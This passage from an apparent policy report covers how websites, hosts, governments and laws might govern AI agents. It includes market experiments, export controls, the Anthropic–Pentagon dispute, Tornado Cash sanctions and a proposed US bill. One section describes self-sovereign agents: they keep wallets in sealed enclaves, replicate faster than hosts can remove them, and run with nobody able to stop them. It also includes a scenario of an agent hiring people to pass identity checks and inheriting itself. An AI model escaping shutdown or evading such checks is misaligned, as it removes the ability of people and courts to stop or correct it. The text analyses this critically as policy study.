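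There is less evidence about charging agents. Some customers of compute hosts pay for priority service, but that doesn't show how the price affects everyone else. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge crawlers a fixed price per request and block those that don't pay. Cloudflare intended it for AI companies that copy pages in bulk, which may react to prices quite differently from a person using an agent to buy shoes.

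A price per request would deter some kinds of abuse much better than others. At 1 cent, an errand of 60 requests costs 60 cents, which many shoppers would accept. Someone who wants to copy 10 million pages pays $100,000 and may give up. But the thief with 4,000 cards pays only $40, and he makes $2,000 if one card in 200 works and earns him $100. The shop could give everyone the first 60 requests free and charge for the rest, but the firm would then have a reason to pose as many customers again.

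### Experiments with market rules

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, also tested how agents respond to a market's rules. In its simulated market, some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. An order counted as a success only if it met every requirement, and a cheaper order scored higher.

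How quickly an offer arrived mattered far more than it should have. The agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it in some conditions. The agents almost never accepted the third offer. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in one market.

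A platform that slows one seller's messages by a few seconds could take away most of that seller's sales without removing it or changing its place in the search results. A first-come, first-served rule would have a similar effect if it let sellers with faster connections answer first. The platform could instead hold all offers for half a minute and deliver them together. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but it might work because the most capable models showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of a list of search results.

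The experiment did vary the number of search results. When agents saw 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested more rules in a simulated freight market with 20 trucking companies and 50 agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each agent had one load to send per day for 30 days. It ranked three companies, and the first with room took the load. The simulation processed loads in random order, so faster agents had no advantage.

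Each company's daily capacity worked like a rate limit on sellers. On the first day, the most popular company was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 OpenAI agents, far more than it could serve. The overflow went to other companies, including some that had no ratings yet. These newcomers carried about 196 of the 1,500 loads. A cap on popular sellers can therefore help new ones earn a reputation, though the agents' principals also paid higher prices.

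Longer lists concentrated demand among OpenAI's agents. The top three companies got 26% to 31% of first choices when these agents saw ten companies or fewer, but 43% when they saw all 20. The share rose largely because a longer list was more likely to include the favourite. Anthropic's agents showed no such rise. Randomising the order of the list made no clear difference, and neither did mixing models from the three developers.

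Showing how much room each company had left that day was the most effective change. The top three companies' share fell from 46% to 29%, and the average benefit to the principals roughly doubled, mainly because fewer loads went undelivered. A busy website could similarly publish how close it is to its limit, so that an agent with no deadline could come back later.

These experiments are good evidence that rules can change what agents choose, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be in real markets. Bansal and colleagues used invented businesses, and their agents did not learn from earlier purchases. Several of their models are now old, and a developer could instruct a newer one to wait for three offers. In the freight market, every agent had nearly the same instructions, which Ezaki and colleagues think exaggerated the initial rush to one company. The trucking companies also set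 prices by a fixed formula, while real ones would try to appeal to the agents. Most of the freight results come from only five or ten runs per rule.

Neither experiment let a principal add agents, so the experiments do not show how quickly a firm would exploit a per-agent cap. The evidence for that comes from real services such as Moltbook, where the average owner had 88 agents.

A large shop could learn more by experimenting on its own site. By Packer's count, a million visitors would include about 2,000 agents. The shop could give half of the principals a looser limit in its agent channel, then compare how many used it and how many opened extra accounts. It would have to run the test for months, since principals need time to notice a limit and find a way round it. Most of the agents would come from Meta and OpenAI, so the shop would learn little about how a student with a home-made agent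 would respond.

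## Can infrastructure stay outside every jurisdiction?

Websites, compute hosts, model companies and most protocol operators have to obey the governments of the countries where they operate. A government can order them to refuse customers whom their own rules would admit. Some engineers have responded by designing infrastructure with no owner who could be ordered to do this.

### Rules that depend on place

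American companies generally may not serve people in Iran, Cuba or North Korea without a licence, and the Treasury can fine a company that does so by mistake. A host usually infers a customer's location from their billing address and IP address, both of which can be misleading. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of some people who had merely visited Iran, then apologised.

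An agent may run in a different country from its user, so there are two locations to get wrong. An engineer in Tehran could rent a machine in Frankfurt through a friend's account, and every shop his agent visited would see a German address. A Canadian on holiday in Havana could lose access to his agent because he logged in from there to check on an order.

Companies also restrict who can use their services in ways that no law requires. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would stop serving companies, wherever they operate, that are majority-owned by firms from countries such as China. A travel agency in Singapore could therefore lose access to the model behind its AI agents if a Chinese company bought the agency.

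Some governments restrict where a host can keep its records. Since 2015 Russia has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in Russia, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not doing so. The European Union lets personal data leave only if it will still be adequately protected. An agent's logs contain a lot of personal data, so a host with customers in both places may need separate machines for them. Even then, location doesn't determine who can read the logs, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a warrant demand data that an American company holds abroad. Two agents could therefore do the same task on the same terms and leave records that different governments can obtain.

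### Eighteen days without two models

Export controls apply to technology as well as goods, and American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied this idea to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

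The order discriminated by nationality, but Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans. It said only that this was necessary to ensure compliance. Presumably it had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, so it may understate the danger. But a customer whose agent had stopped working could not judge the order without the government's reasons.

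The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30 after a review, as Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

In the meantime, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every piece of software that could call the models, directly or indirectly, and to check whether foreign staff could reach them through automated workflows. It also warned that a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model, and suggested that companies record which substitute they used. This is good advice for agents, because a principal may not know which model his agent uses. If the man's shopping agent ran on Fable 5, it would have stopped that Friday evening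 unless its developer had arranged a replacement, in which case it would have kept spending his money using a model he had not chosen.

### A government that wanted no restrictions

In February the US government had punished Anthropic for restricting its models too much. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate.

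The Pentagon was demanding indifference to conduct, and in practice it already had most of it, because Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The two limits existed only in a contract, so the dispute was about who had the right to decide which uses to allow. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

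Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier it considers a danger to its systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

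The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude inside military systems. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but could not impose such sweeping penalties.

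On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, as ABC News reports in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The statute mentions sabotage and other ways to "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority decided that these words require no bad motive, so it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

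On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, and the September ruling stands until it does. Morse notes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, which makes a rehearing likely.

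Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because commanders need to know that a system will work. But this mainly justifies buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is a weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Anthropic.

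CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, worries that the ruling treats openly stated licence terms like hostile sabotage. If the ruling stands, a compute host that forbids some military uses of its machines might face the same label. Hosts that want defence contracts would then have a reason to write fewer conduct rules, at least for the military. In June the government wanted Anthropic to look very closely at who its other customers were, and the Pentagon never asked the company to be indifferent to what everyone did with Claude.

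### Moving to the laxest host

A principal who dislikes one country's rules can rent a machine in another. In 2000 a company named HavenCo tried to build a business on this by renting out computers on Sealand, a wartime gun platform in the North Sea whose owners claimed it was an independent country. Even HavenCo banned spam, child pornography and attacks on other computers, and its internet connections depended on companies on land. It attracted only about a dozen customers, mostly gambling sites, and went offline in 2008. Most businesses probably did not need that much protection from the law and could rent cheaper machines elsewhere.

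Agents can move more easily than HavenCo's customers could, but four things limit how far it pays to go.

The need to make payments restrains most operators who try to stay outside every jurisdiction. An operator can rent a server on a distant island, but their agent still needs a card that shops accept, and that card comes from a regulated bank.

*Speed* matters little for an errand that runs overnight. If distance adds 0.2 seconds to each of 60 steps, the errand takes 12 seconds longer. The same delay would make an agent too slow to compete for trades made within milliseconds.

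A host's bad reputation affects all its customers, so shops that screen by internet address will turn away the honest ones too. An agent could sign its requests to show that it is trustworthy, but the signature would link it to its developer or principal, whose identity the agent had moved abroad to hide.

*Access to strong models* is the fourth limit. The best models mostly come from American companies, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. A principal who needs the best model has to accept an American company's terms, wherever his machine is, but someone testing stolen cards can use a weaker model.

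These limits constrain honest businesses much more than thieves. The hosts with the loosest rules will therefore tend to attract the worst customers, and their reputations will fall until few others want to use them. This somewhat weakens the fear that every host will have to relax its rules to compete. But strict governments can push honest customers away too. After June 12, a German company had good reason to prefer a weaker model that it could run itself.

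Governments also pursue hosts that move. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company that served criminals. In November it sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza had used to move its operations.

A principal could instead spread an agent over several countries, though this also exposes the agent to more governments. Suppose the agent needs four services, each in a different country, and each country has a 20% chance of cutting off its service within a year. The chance of losing at least one service is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If each service also has a spare in yet another country, the agent loses that service only if both countries cut it off, which has a 4% chance. The chance of losing at least one of the four then falls to 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Spares therefore help more than one very remote host. The real risk is higher than 15% because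 countries do not act independently. A single American sanction can make suppliers in many countries drop a customer, since those suppliers also need American banks.

### What it takes to run without permission

If every company has an address, the alternative is to depend on no particular company. Designers of such systems combine several technologies.

A public blockchain keeps the same ledger on thousands of independent computers, so no single operator can erase an entry or refuse a payment. It can also store small programs, called smart contracts, which run automatically when somebody pays to use them. Developers can make these contracts impossible to change.

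Permissionless compute, which anyone can buy without an account or approval, extends this to ordinary computing. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) reports that services already sell answers from open-weight models this way for cryptocurrency. However, some of these services are companies, which can start requiring accounts later.

A hardware enclave, the protected part of a chip used in confidential computing, can also keep out the person who launched the agent. The agent can create secret keys inside the enclave, and the chip can prove to outsiders which program is running there without revealing the keys. Whoever holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls its funds, so an agent that keeps its keys in the enclave can hold money that the person who launched it cannot take back.

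ERC-8004's three registries help strangers find and assess agents. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered entry that points to a file listing what the agent does and how to contact it. Clients can post ratings in the reputation registry. The validation registry records the results of checks, such as an outsider rerunning an agent's work and comparing the answers. Anthropic can drop a server from its directory for any reason, but no company can quietly leave an agent out of these registries.

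An entry doesn't show who is responsible for an agent. The entry's owner can also transfer it, so a thief could buy an agent with years of good ratings. Since one person can pose as a thousand satisfied clients, a shop has to decide whose ratings to count. Most shops will probably leave that to a scoring service. The service could then shut out a student's agent about as effectively as Cloudflare's list could, although a shop could switch services without the student having to register again.

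### How close is a self-sovereign agent?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what would happen if an agent could use such technologies to keep itself running. They define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that acquires and spends its own resources, and that plans and acts without continuing human participation. They describe four levels of independence:

1. The agent uses tools, but a human pays for everything. Anyone who closes the account stops it.
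2. It earns at least as much as it spends on models, tools, machines, fees and failed attempts. It still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
3. It can start copies of itself elsewhere, so that the loss of one machine no longer matters much.
4. It can also revise its own methods and code when platforms change their rules or its income dries up.

Qu and colleagues argue that every part of this already exists in some form. Agents can hold cryptocurrency and pay for computing with it. One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, so an agent with that income could just about afford to run on it. But the blog earned its money through a platform, which could have suspended it for publishing so many machine-written posts.

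Reliable income was the main thing missing. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test, a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of real freelance projects. Agents have improved a lot since, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Qu and colleagues also found no good tests that measured an agent's income and costs together. They expected small errors to accumulate over long jobs, and thought an agent that rewrote its own methods might damage skills it already had. These problems still matter for an agent that must run for years with nobody to repair it.

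They say the third level requires copies to appear faster than other people remove them. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average. If hosts remove a copy after five days on average, the number of copies shrinks. If removal takes twenty days, the number grows. Hosts therefore don't have to catch every copy immediately to shrink the group, but copies could survive on a few slow hosts and keep the whole group going.

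The best-known experiment is Spore.fun, which began in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how its agents ran in sealed enclaves, held their own wallets and social media accounts, and issued cryptocurrency tokens to pay their costs. The agents also bred successors, though only some lines survived. The agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and their descendants diverged in behavior, partly because of what they read on social media.

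Spore.fun is decent evidence that agents can hold money and keep running without a human directing each step. It is much weaker evidence that they can earn a living, since people who buy the agents' tokens are mostly speculating on the price, not paying for useful work. Qu and colleagues similarly note that most agents of this kind depend on one source of income, usually the sale of novelty tokens, and that a platform can cut off that income by changing its policy.

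They nevertheless reject the argument that cloud companies and governments can prevent self-sovereign agents altogether, writing that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That is probably right, but prevalence matters a great deal, because a world with ten such agents is much safer than one with ten million, even if a single one could do serious damage.

### What the Tornado Cash sanctions reached

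Governments have already tried to stop Tornado Cash, a program with no operator. Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can trace their payments. Tornado Cash hides the trail. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 10 ether, in a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that the user made one of the deposits without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools.

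In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash. It said that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Americans could no longer use it legally, but the effect varied greatly from one part to another:

| Part of Tornado Cash | What happened |
|---|---|
| The pools on the blockchain | They kept working |
| The main website | It went offline, though copies appeared |
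| The code on GitHub | GitHub removed it, then restored it in September 2022 |
| Stablecoins at the listed addresses | Their issuer, Circle, froze about $75,000 |
| Companies that connect software to Ethereum | Large ones blocked requests involving the pools |
| Operators who add blocks to the ledger | Many left out such payments for a time, but others included them |
| The developers | Courts in two countries convicted one each |

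Use of the service fell sharply but never stopped. Most of the companies in the table acted within days, while the users who challenged the sanctions waited more than two years for a federal appeals court to rule in their favour, in November 2024. The Treasury can block the property of foreign people and organisations, but the judges held that code nobody can own, change or switch off is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling covered only the unchangeable pools, so it gives little protection to software that somebody still controls.

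It also did not protect the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of laundering money and violating sanctions. Storm had been unable to change the pools for years, but prosecutors stressed that he and his partners had run the website and profited from the service.

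An agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash's pools were. The pools do nothing until a user calls them, and the user pays. An agent has to pay for its own model and machines every day. A language model is far too large to run on the blockchain, so it runs on a physical computer in somebody's building. The agent stops if it can't spend its money or find someone willing to provide a machine.

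### Where the control goes

These networks move control to four other groups, some of which are easier to find than others.

*Chip makers* vouch for enclaves. An outsider trusts an enclave's report about its program because the signature leads back to the company that made the chip, and that company can stop vouching for a type of chip, for instance after someone finds a flaw. In October 2025 researchers also extracted secret keys from such chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. They needed physical access to the machine, which its owner has. The owner can also unplug the machine. It would be more accurate to say that no one person could stop all the copies of agents like Spore.fun's than to say, as Hu and Long do, that no human could reach in and stop them.

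*Stablecoin issuers* control the most convenient money. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency that tracks an ordinary currency such as the dollar, and the largest issuers can freeze the coins at any address. An agent can avoid this by holding ether, but its price might fall by a third in the month the agent's bills are due.

Most software connects to blockchains through *gateways*, because running one's own connection is inconvenient. An agent can do that work itself, so control over gateways restricts agents less than it restricts people. But the agent's customers will usually pay it through a gateway.

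*Token holders* govern many of these networks, and their votes are proportional to the tokens they hold. In May 2023 an attacker hid malicious code in a proposal to Tornado Cash's voters. After they approved it, he gave himself 1.2 million votes, more than everyone else had cast, and could then change nearly everything except the pools. In 2016 the Ethereum community rewrote the ledger itself to reverse a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. Some members refused to accept the change, and the network split in two.

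The pools come close to credible neutrality, since everyone can see that the same code applies to every user. But the code applies regardless of conduct, which favoured the hackers over the people they had stolen from. The rest of the network treats users less equally. Rich token holders have more votes than poor ones, and Circle treats listed addresses differently from others.

A government has fewer points of control over this arrangement than over a cloud company, but those that remain can be powerful and quick. Hu and Fangting expect governments to deal with ownerless agents mainly by having websites delist them and stablecoin issuers freeze their funds. They compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate. Freezing their wallets would stop many agents without anyone having to find the machines they run on. But an honest principal could lose his agent's savings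 in the same way, and he might never learn why.

### With nobody to stop the agent

People who want infrastructure that resists censorship can point to good uses. After the sanctions on Tornado Cash, Vitalik Buterin said he had used it to send money to Ukraine, partly to protect the recipients. A dissident whose government controls the local hosts has few safe alternatives to such infrastructure. When Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for 18 days because of an order whose grounds the company did not fully know, an open-weight model on permissionless compute would have kept running.

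The same protection covers an agent that harms people. Its victims may have no operator to ask to stop it. Hu and Fangting observe that responsibility is spread across model companies, chip makers, compute networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside the enclave. A court might find that each contributed a little without doing anything wrong.

The principal may also be dead. In one of Hu and Fangting's scenarios, a family has the death certificate, the will and a court order, but nobody to serve them on, and the dead man's agent keeps trading. Hu and Fangting imagine a future Ethereum standard that would require every agent to have a human owner and an heir, then look for ways to cheat it. Someone could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. An agent could hire people to pass identity checks for it and so inherit itself. Each repair requires more registrars and courts,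 which the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary. This is a thought experiment that language models helped devise, but the difficulty is real, because a rule that every agent needs a human owner works only if someone can reliably check that the owner is human.

Qu and colleagues suggest using an agent's own assets to pay for the harm it causes. A court could fine the agent or seize its funds, and the law could require it to carry insurance. The people who launched it or profited from it would stay liable, so that they could not use the agent to avoid responsibility. This could work where the money is in stablecoins or the founders are known. It does little against an anonymous agent that holds ether and has already spent most of it.

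Agents that no one can overrule are also a risk to their own principals. Hu and Long invited people to design agents that would carry out their wishes forever after they died. They recall that Franz Kafka told his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. An agent in a sealed enclave would have burned them, but Brod refused, which is why *The Trial* exists.

Most of the good uses do not require an agent that nobody can stop. A dissident needs a host that her government cannot order to stop her agent, but she can keep the power to stop it herself. She could run it on permissionless compute and hold a key that shuts it down and returns its money. If it started to harass her contacts or waste her savings, she could end it within a minute. Police who arrested her could force her to hand over the key. The key also wouldn't help against a thief's agent, because the thief would hold the key and not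 want to use it. But it would prevent many accidents, and somebody would still be in charge of the agent.

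## Could the law require equal treatment of agents?

A government can order a provider to admit customers, just as it can order it to refuse them. No general American law now requires websites to admit agents, but in June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed one for the largest sites. In July, Pattison and colleagues set out principles that could justify it.

### The right to send an agent

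Pattison and colleagues propose three principles. *Delegation* would ordinarily let anyone who may use a service use it through an authorised agent. *Transparency* would require sites to disclose which agents they admit or block and why, and agents to identify themselves and their principals. *Proportional restriction* would let a site limit agents only to address a concrete risk, and only as far as necessary.

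The case for delegation is that the agent acts on its user's authority and claims no right of its own. If a relative decides on treatment for an unconscious patient, a doctor who ignores the relative overrides the patient's authority. Likewise, a shop that turns away a customer's agent turns away the customer. Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a browser, which sites normally let their visitors choose.

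They raise the objection that a site can stop customers from handing their access to another person, much as a gym can refuse a member's friend who arrives with the member's card. They answer that a person using someone else's access may get something he would otherwise have to pay for, while an AI agent gets no such benefit and would never have been a customer.

This answer works for the program but not so well for its developer, which may learn what the man wanted and what he bought. Pattison and colleagues would treat an agent that collects training data during an errand as exceeding its authority. This rule is sensible, but a shop can't see what the developer does with the data. The comparison with the patient is also imperfect, because she cannot decide for herself, whereas the man could buy his own shoes. Someone whose disability makes a site nearly unusable has a stronger claim to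 send an agent than he does.

Delegation can also conflict with transparency. Anyone can look at shoes online without giving a name, but they would lose that anonymity if their agent named them. Pattison and colleagues would therefore let the agent show that somebody has authorised it without identifying the person.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* starts from a similar presumption of access but also gives the agent the same obligations as its user. If a user needs a subscription to read a newspaper, so does the user's agent. Each site would publish its rules for agents in a file named agents.txt, and the rules could vary with an agent's purpose. Sites would use rate limits instead of blocking agents altogether.

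Pattison and colleagues treat a rate limit as only one of the measures a site might choose. Their approach suits banks better, because a hijacked agent may need only one request to transfer someone's savings elsewhere.

### Can a site still choose its visitors?

Amazon and other platforms argue that they own their services and need not open them to competitors. American antitrust law largely supports them. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a rival's customer that Verizon had broken antitrust law by sharing its phone network badly. A telecommunications statute required Verizon to share the network, but the Court found that companies generally have no antitrust duty to help their rivals.

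Pattison and colleagues accept that existing law is against their position and want to change it. They point out that people already use software to control how they see a site. Screen readers read pages aloud, ad blockers remove advertisements, and the law has long protected both. This is good support for a right to read a site through an agent, but weaker support for a right to act through one, because an ad blocker can't place orders.

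They also argue that platforms present themselves as neutral forums when people blame them for their users' behaviour, and so shouldn't control how people reach the content. This moral argument has some force against a social network but little against a bank, which never claimed to be a forum. Section 230, the American law that protects sites from liability for most of what their users post, doesn't require neutrality, and it also covers sites that remove posts they dislike.

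Some sites have good reasons to prefer people to agents. In March 2026 an agent named TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent acknowledged that it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. If delegation were the only consideration, anyone who may edit Wikipedia could send an agent to do it, but hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check the edits. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles. They would also let support groups and similar forums keep agents out if the forums can justify it.

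They are much less sympathetic to sites that fear losing advertising revenue. They think this loss may not justify blocking agents, because users may block advertisements. That seems fair to Amazon but hard on a small review site that has no other income. Pattison and colleagues would permit restrictions based on a site's costs, and they hope that agents will pay publishers small sums for what they read. Until such payments are common, a legal right of access should probably apply only to large sites, since a person turned away by one small site can usually go to another.

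### Testing one refusal

Pattison and colleagues borrow a proportionality test from constitutional law to judge restrictions. The site must first identify a concrete risk, supported by evidence such as past incidents or safety tests. It must then show that the restriction helps reduce that risk, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the benefits justify the burdens.

Consider Amazon's ban on Muse. One of Amazon's complaints was that agents bypass its personalised pages. That reason would probably fail at once, since Pattison and colleagues don't accept protecting a competitive position as a valid aim. Amazon's objection to Meta storing customers' passwords is more serious. The test would go roughly like this:

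1. **Does the ban help?** Yes. If Muse cannot use Amazon, customers have less reason to give Meta their Amazon passwords, so a break-in at Meta would expose fewer accounts.
2. **Would a milder measure work as well?** For searches, yes. Muse doesn't need a password to look at shoes, so Amazon could let it search and stop it at the sign-in page. For purchases, customers could sign in on Amazon's own page and give Muse a limited pass. But Amazon would have to build that system, and Muse would have to identify itself.
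3. **Do the benefits justify the costs?** Suppose the ban on purchases prevents one theft per 100,000 errands, with an average loss of $500. The ban then saves half a cent per errand, which is much less than most shoppers would pay to save ten minutes. If it prevents one theft per 1,000 errands, it saves 50 cents, and the answer is less clear.

The ban on searches therefore fails. A temporary ban on purchases might be justified if thefts are common enough, but would be hard to defend once Muse identified itself and could use a limited pass.

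The theft rates in this example are invented, and in a real dispute Amazon would know the true rate much better than a regulator. A site could exaggerate the danger, so the test works only if someone can demand the site's evidence. JPMorgan has a better case than Amazon, because thieves can take more from a bank account and the bank offers customers another way to share their data.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

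U.S. Senator Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29. It would give people a right to appoint "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform. The authorisation would have to be limited in scope and revocable by the user.

The duty to admit these agents falls on consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. The draft mentions social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services. Amazon would almost certainly qualify, and the largest banks and chatbots might, but a small shoe shop would not. Operators of agent protocols and compute hosts that serve only businesses also appear to fall outside the draft, so it covers only part of what an agent depends on.

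A covered platform would have to maintain an interface through which agents can shop, post and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". It could not give its own agent a better connection than competing agents. It would have to publish instructions for using the interface and give notice before changing it. A redesign that unreasonably kept agents out would break the law even if the platform hadn't intended it to.

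The platform could set limits on how often agents visit and charge those that exceed them. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The fees and limits would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of serving the agents, and a developer could ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to review them.

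In return, agents would owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. An agent could not benefit itself at its user's expense or use that user's data for advertising. It would have to act as carefully as a prudent person and keep records that the user could inspect. Users could not waive these duties, so a developer could not avoid them with a long consent form.

But the user could tell the agent to delete its records. That would help the nurse who wants to keep her search for a journalist private, but it would also help a principal who wants to hide a fraud. The draft sets no minimum period for keeping records.

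A platform could refuse an agent in four situations:

- Its provider has not registered with the FTC.
- The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity.
- The customer has withdrawn consent.
- The agent does not meet the platform's privacy and security standards.

The FTC would enforce the law and count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule is a little over $50,000 per violation, so a platform that unlawfully shut out the agents of 10,000 people could in theory owe more than $500 million. Courts rarely impose penalties close to the maximum, but even a small fraction of it could make a platform cautious about refusing agents.

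### From draft to bill

Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Three weeks of public discussion apparently produced no major redesign of the June draft. Both versions are 25 pages long, and Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the introduced bill includes the same right to appoint an agent, the same equal-access rule, and the same registration and enforcement by the FTC.

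The law firm points out that the bill does not address agents that operate a customer's own browser, the arrangement behind Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. The bill would create a separate entrance for agents, where a platform could apply special security rules and revoke an agent's access. It also leaves open who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If a customer asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than expected, the loss could fall on the customer, the hotel, the platform or the developer. The June draft would have a working group of government agencies develop proposals for such problems.

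U.S. Senate records list Warner as the only sponsor and show that the bill was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Since 2019, Warner has also introduced versions of the ACCESS Act, which would make it easier for people to switch between social networks. No version has become law, although the 2025 one had a Republican and a Democratic co-sponsor.

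### Equal among registered agents

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, promises that startups will be able to compete with the largest companies "on equal terms". But a platform may refuse an agent solely because its provider has not registered, so those terms apply only to agents from registered providers. The scheme is therefore neutral among the agents that the FTC accepts, and its overall fairness depends on how the FTC chooses them.

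The draft counts someone who runs an agent only for himself as a provider. A student who built his own shopping agent would therefore have to register with the FTC before the agent could use Amazon's interface, and he would owe himself all the duties of a professional provider.

Registration might be easy, because the draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own declaration that it meets the rules. But the agency or an approved certification body has up to 180 days to evaluate it, and it isn't clear whether an agent may begin work before the evaluation ends. If it may, the student's agent could start shopping the same afternoon. A six-month wait would matter little to Meta, but the student may have given up or written a different agent by then.

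Certification could create another advantage for large companies. A certified agent would be presumed to comply unless opponents proved otherwise. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that got most of its revenue from one agent provider or large platform. But a certifier that got 30% from each of three large companies would qualify, and it might be slow to approve a product that threatened all three.

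Warner's office defends registration as protection against malicious programs that pretend to help users, citing "This Is Your Digital Life", a Facebook personality quiz that collected data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit card can do more damage than a quiz. Registration would also replace many companies' private lists with one public procedure. A company may drop an agent because it dislikes competition, but the FTC could remove a provider only for breaking the listed duties.

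However, a single public list could become a target for political pressure, because an agent that lost its registration would lose its right to use every covered platform at once. The draft could reduce both this risk and the burden on the student by exempting people who run a single agent for themselves from registration, at least for searches and small purchases. Platforms could still limit these agents' requests and block any that misbehaved.

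### Security rules that shelter a rival

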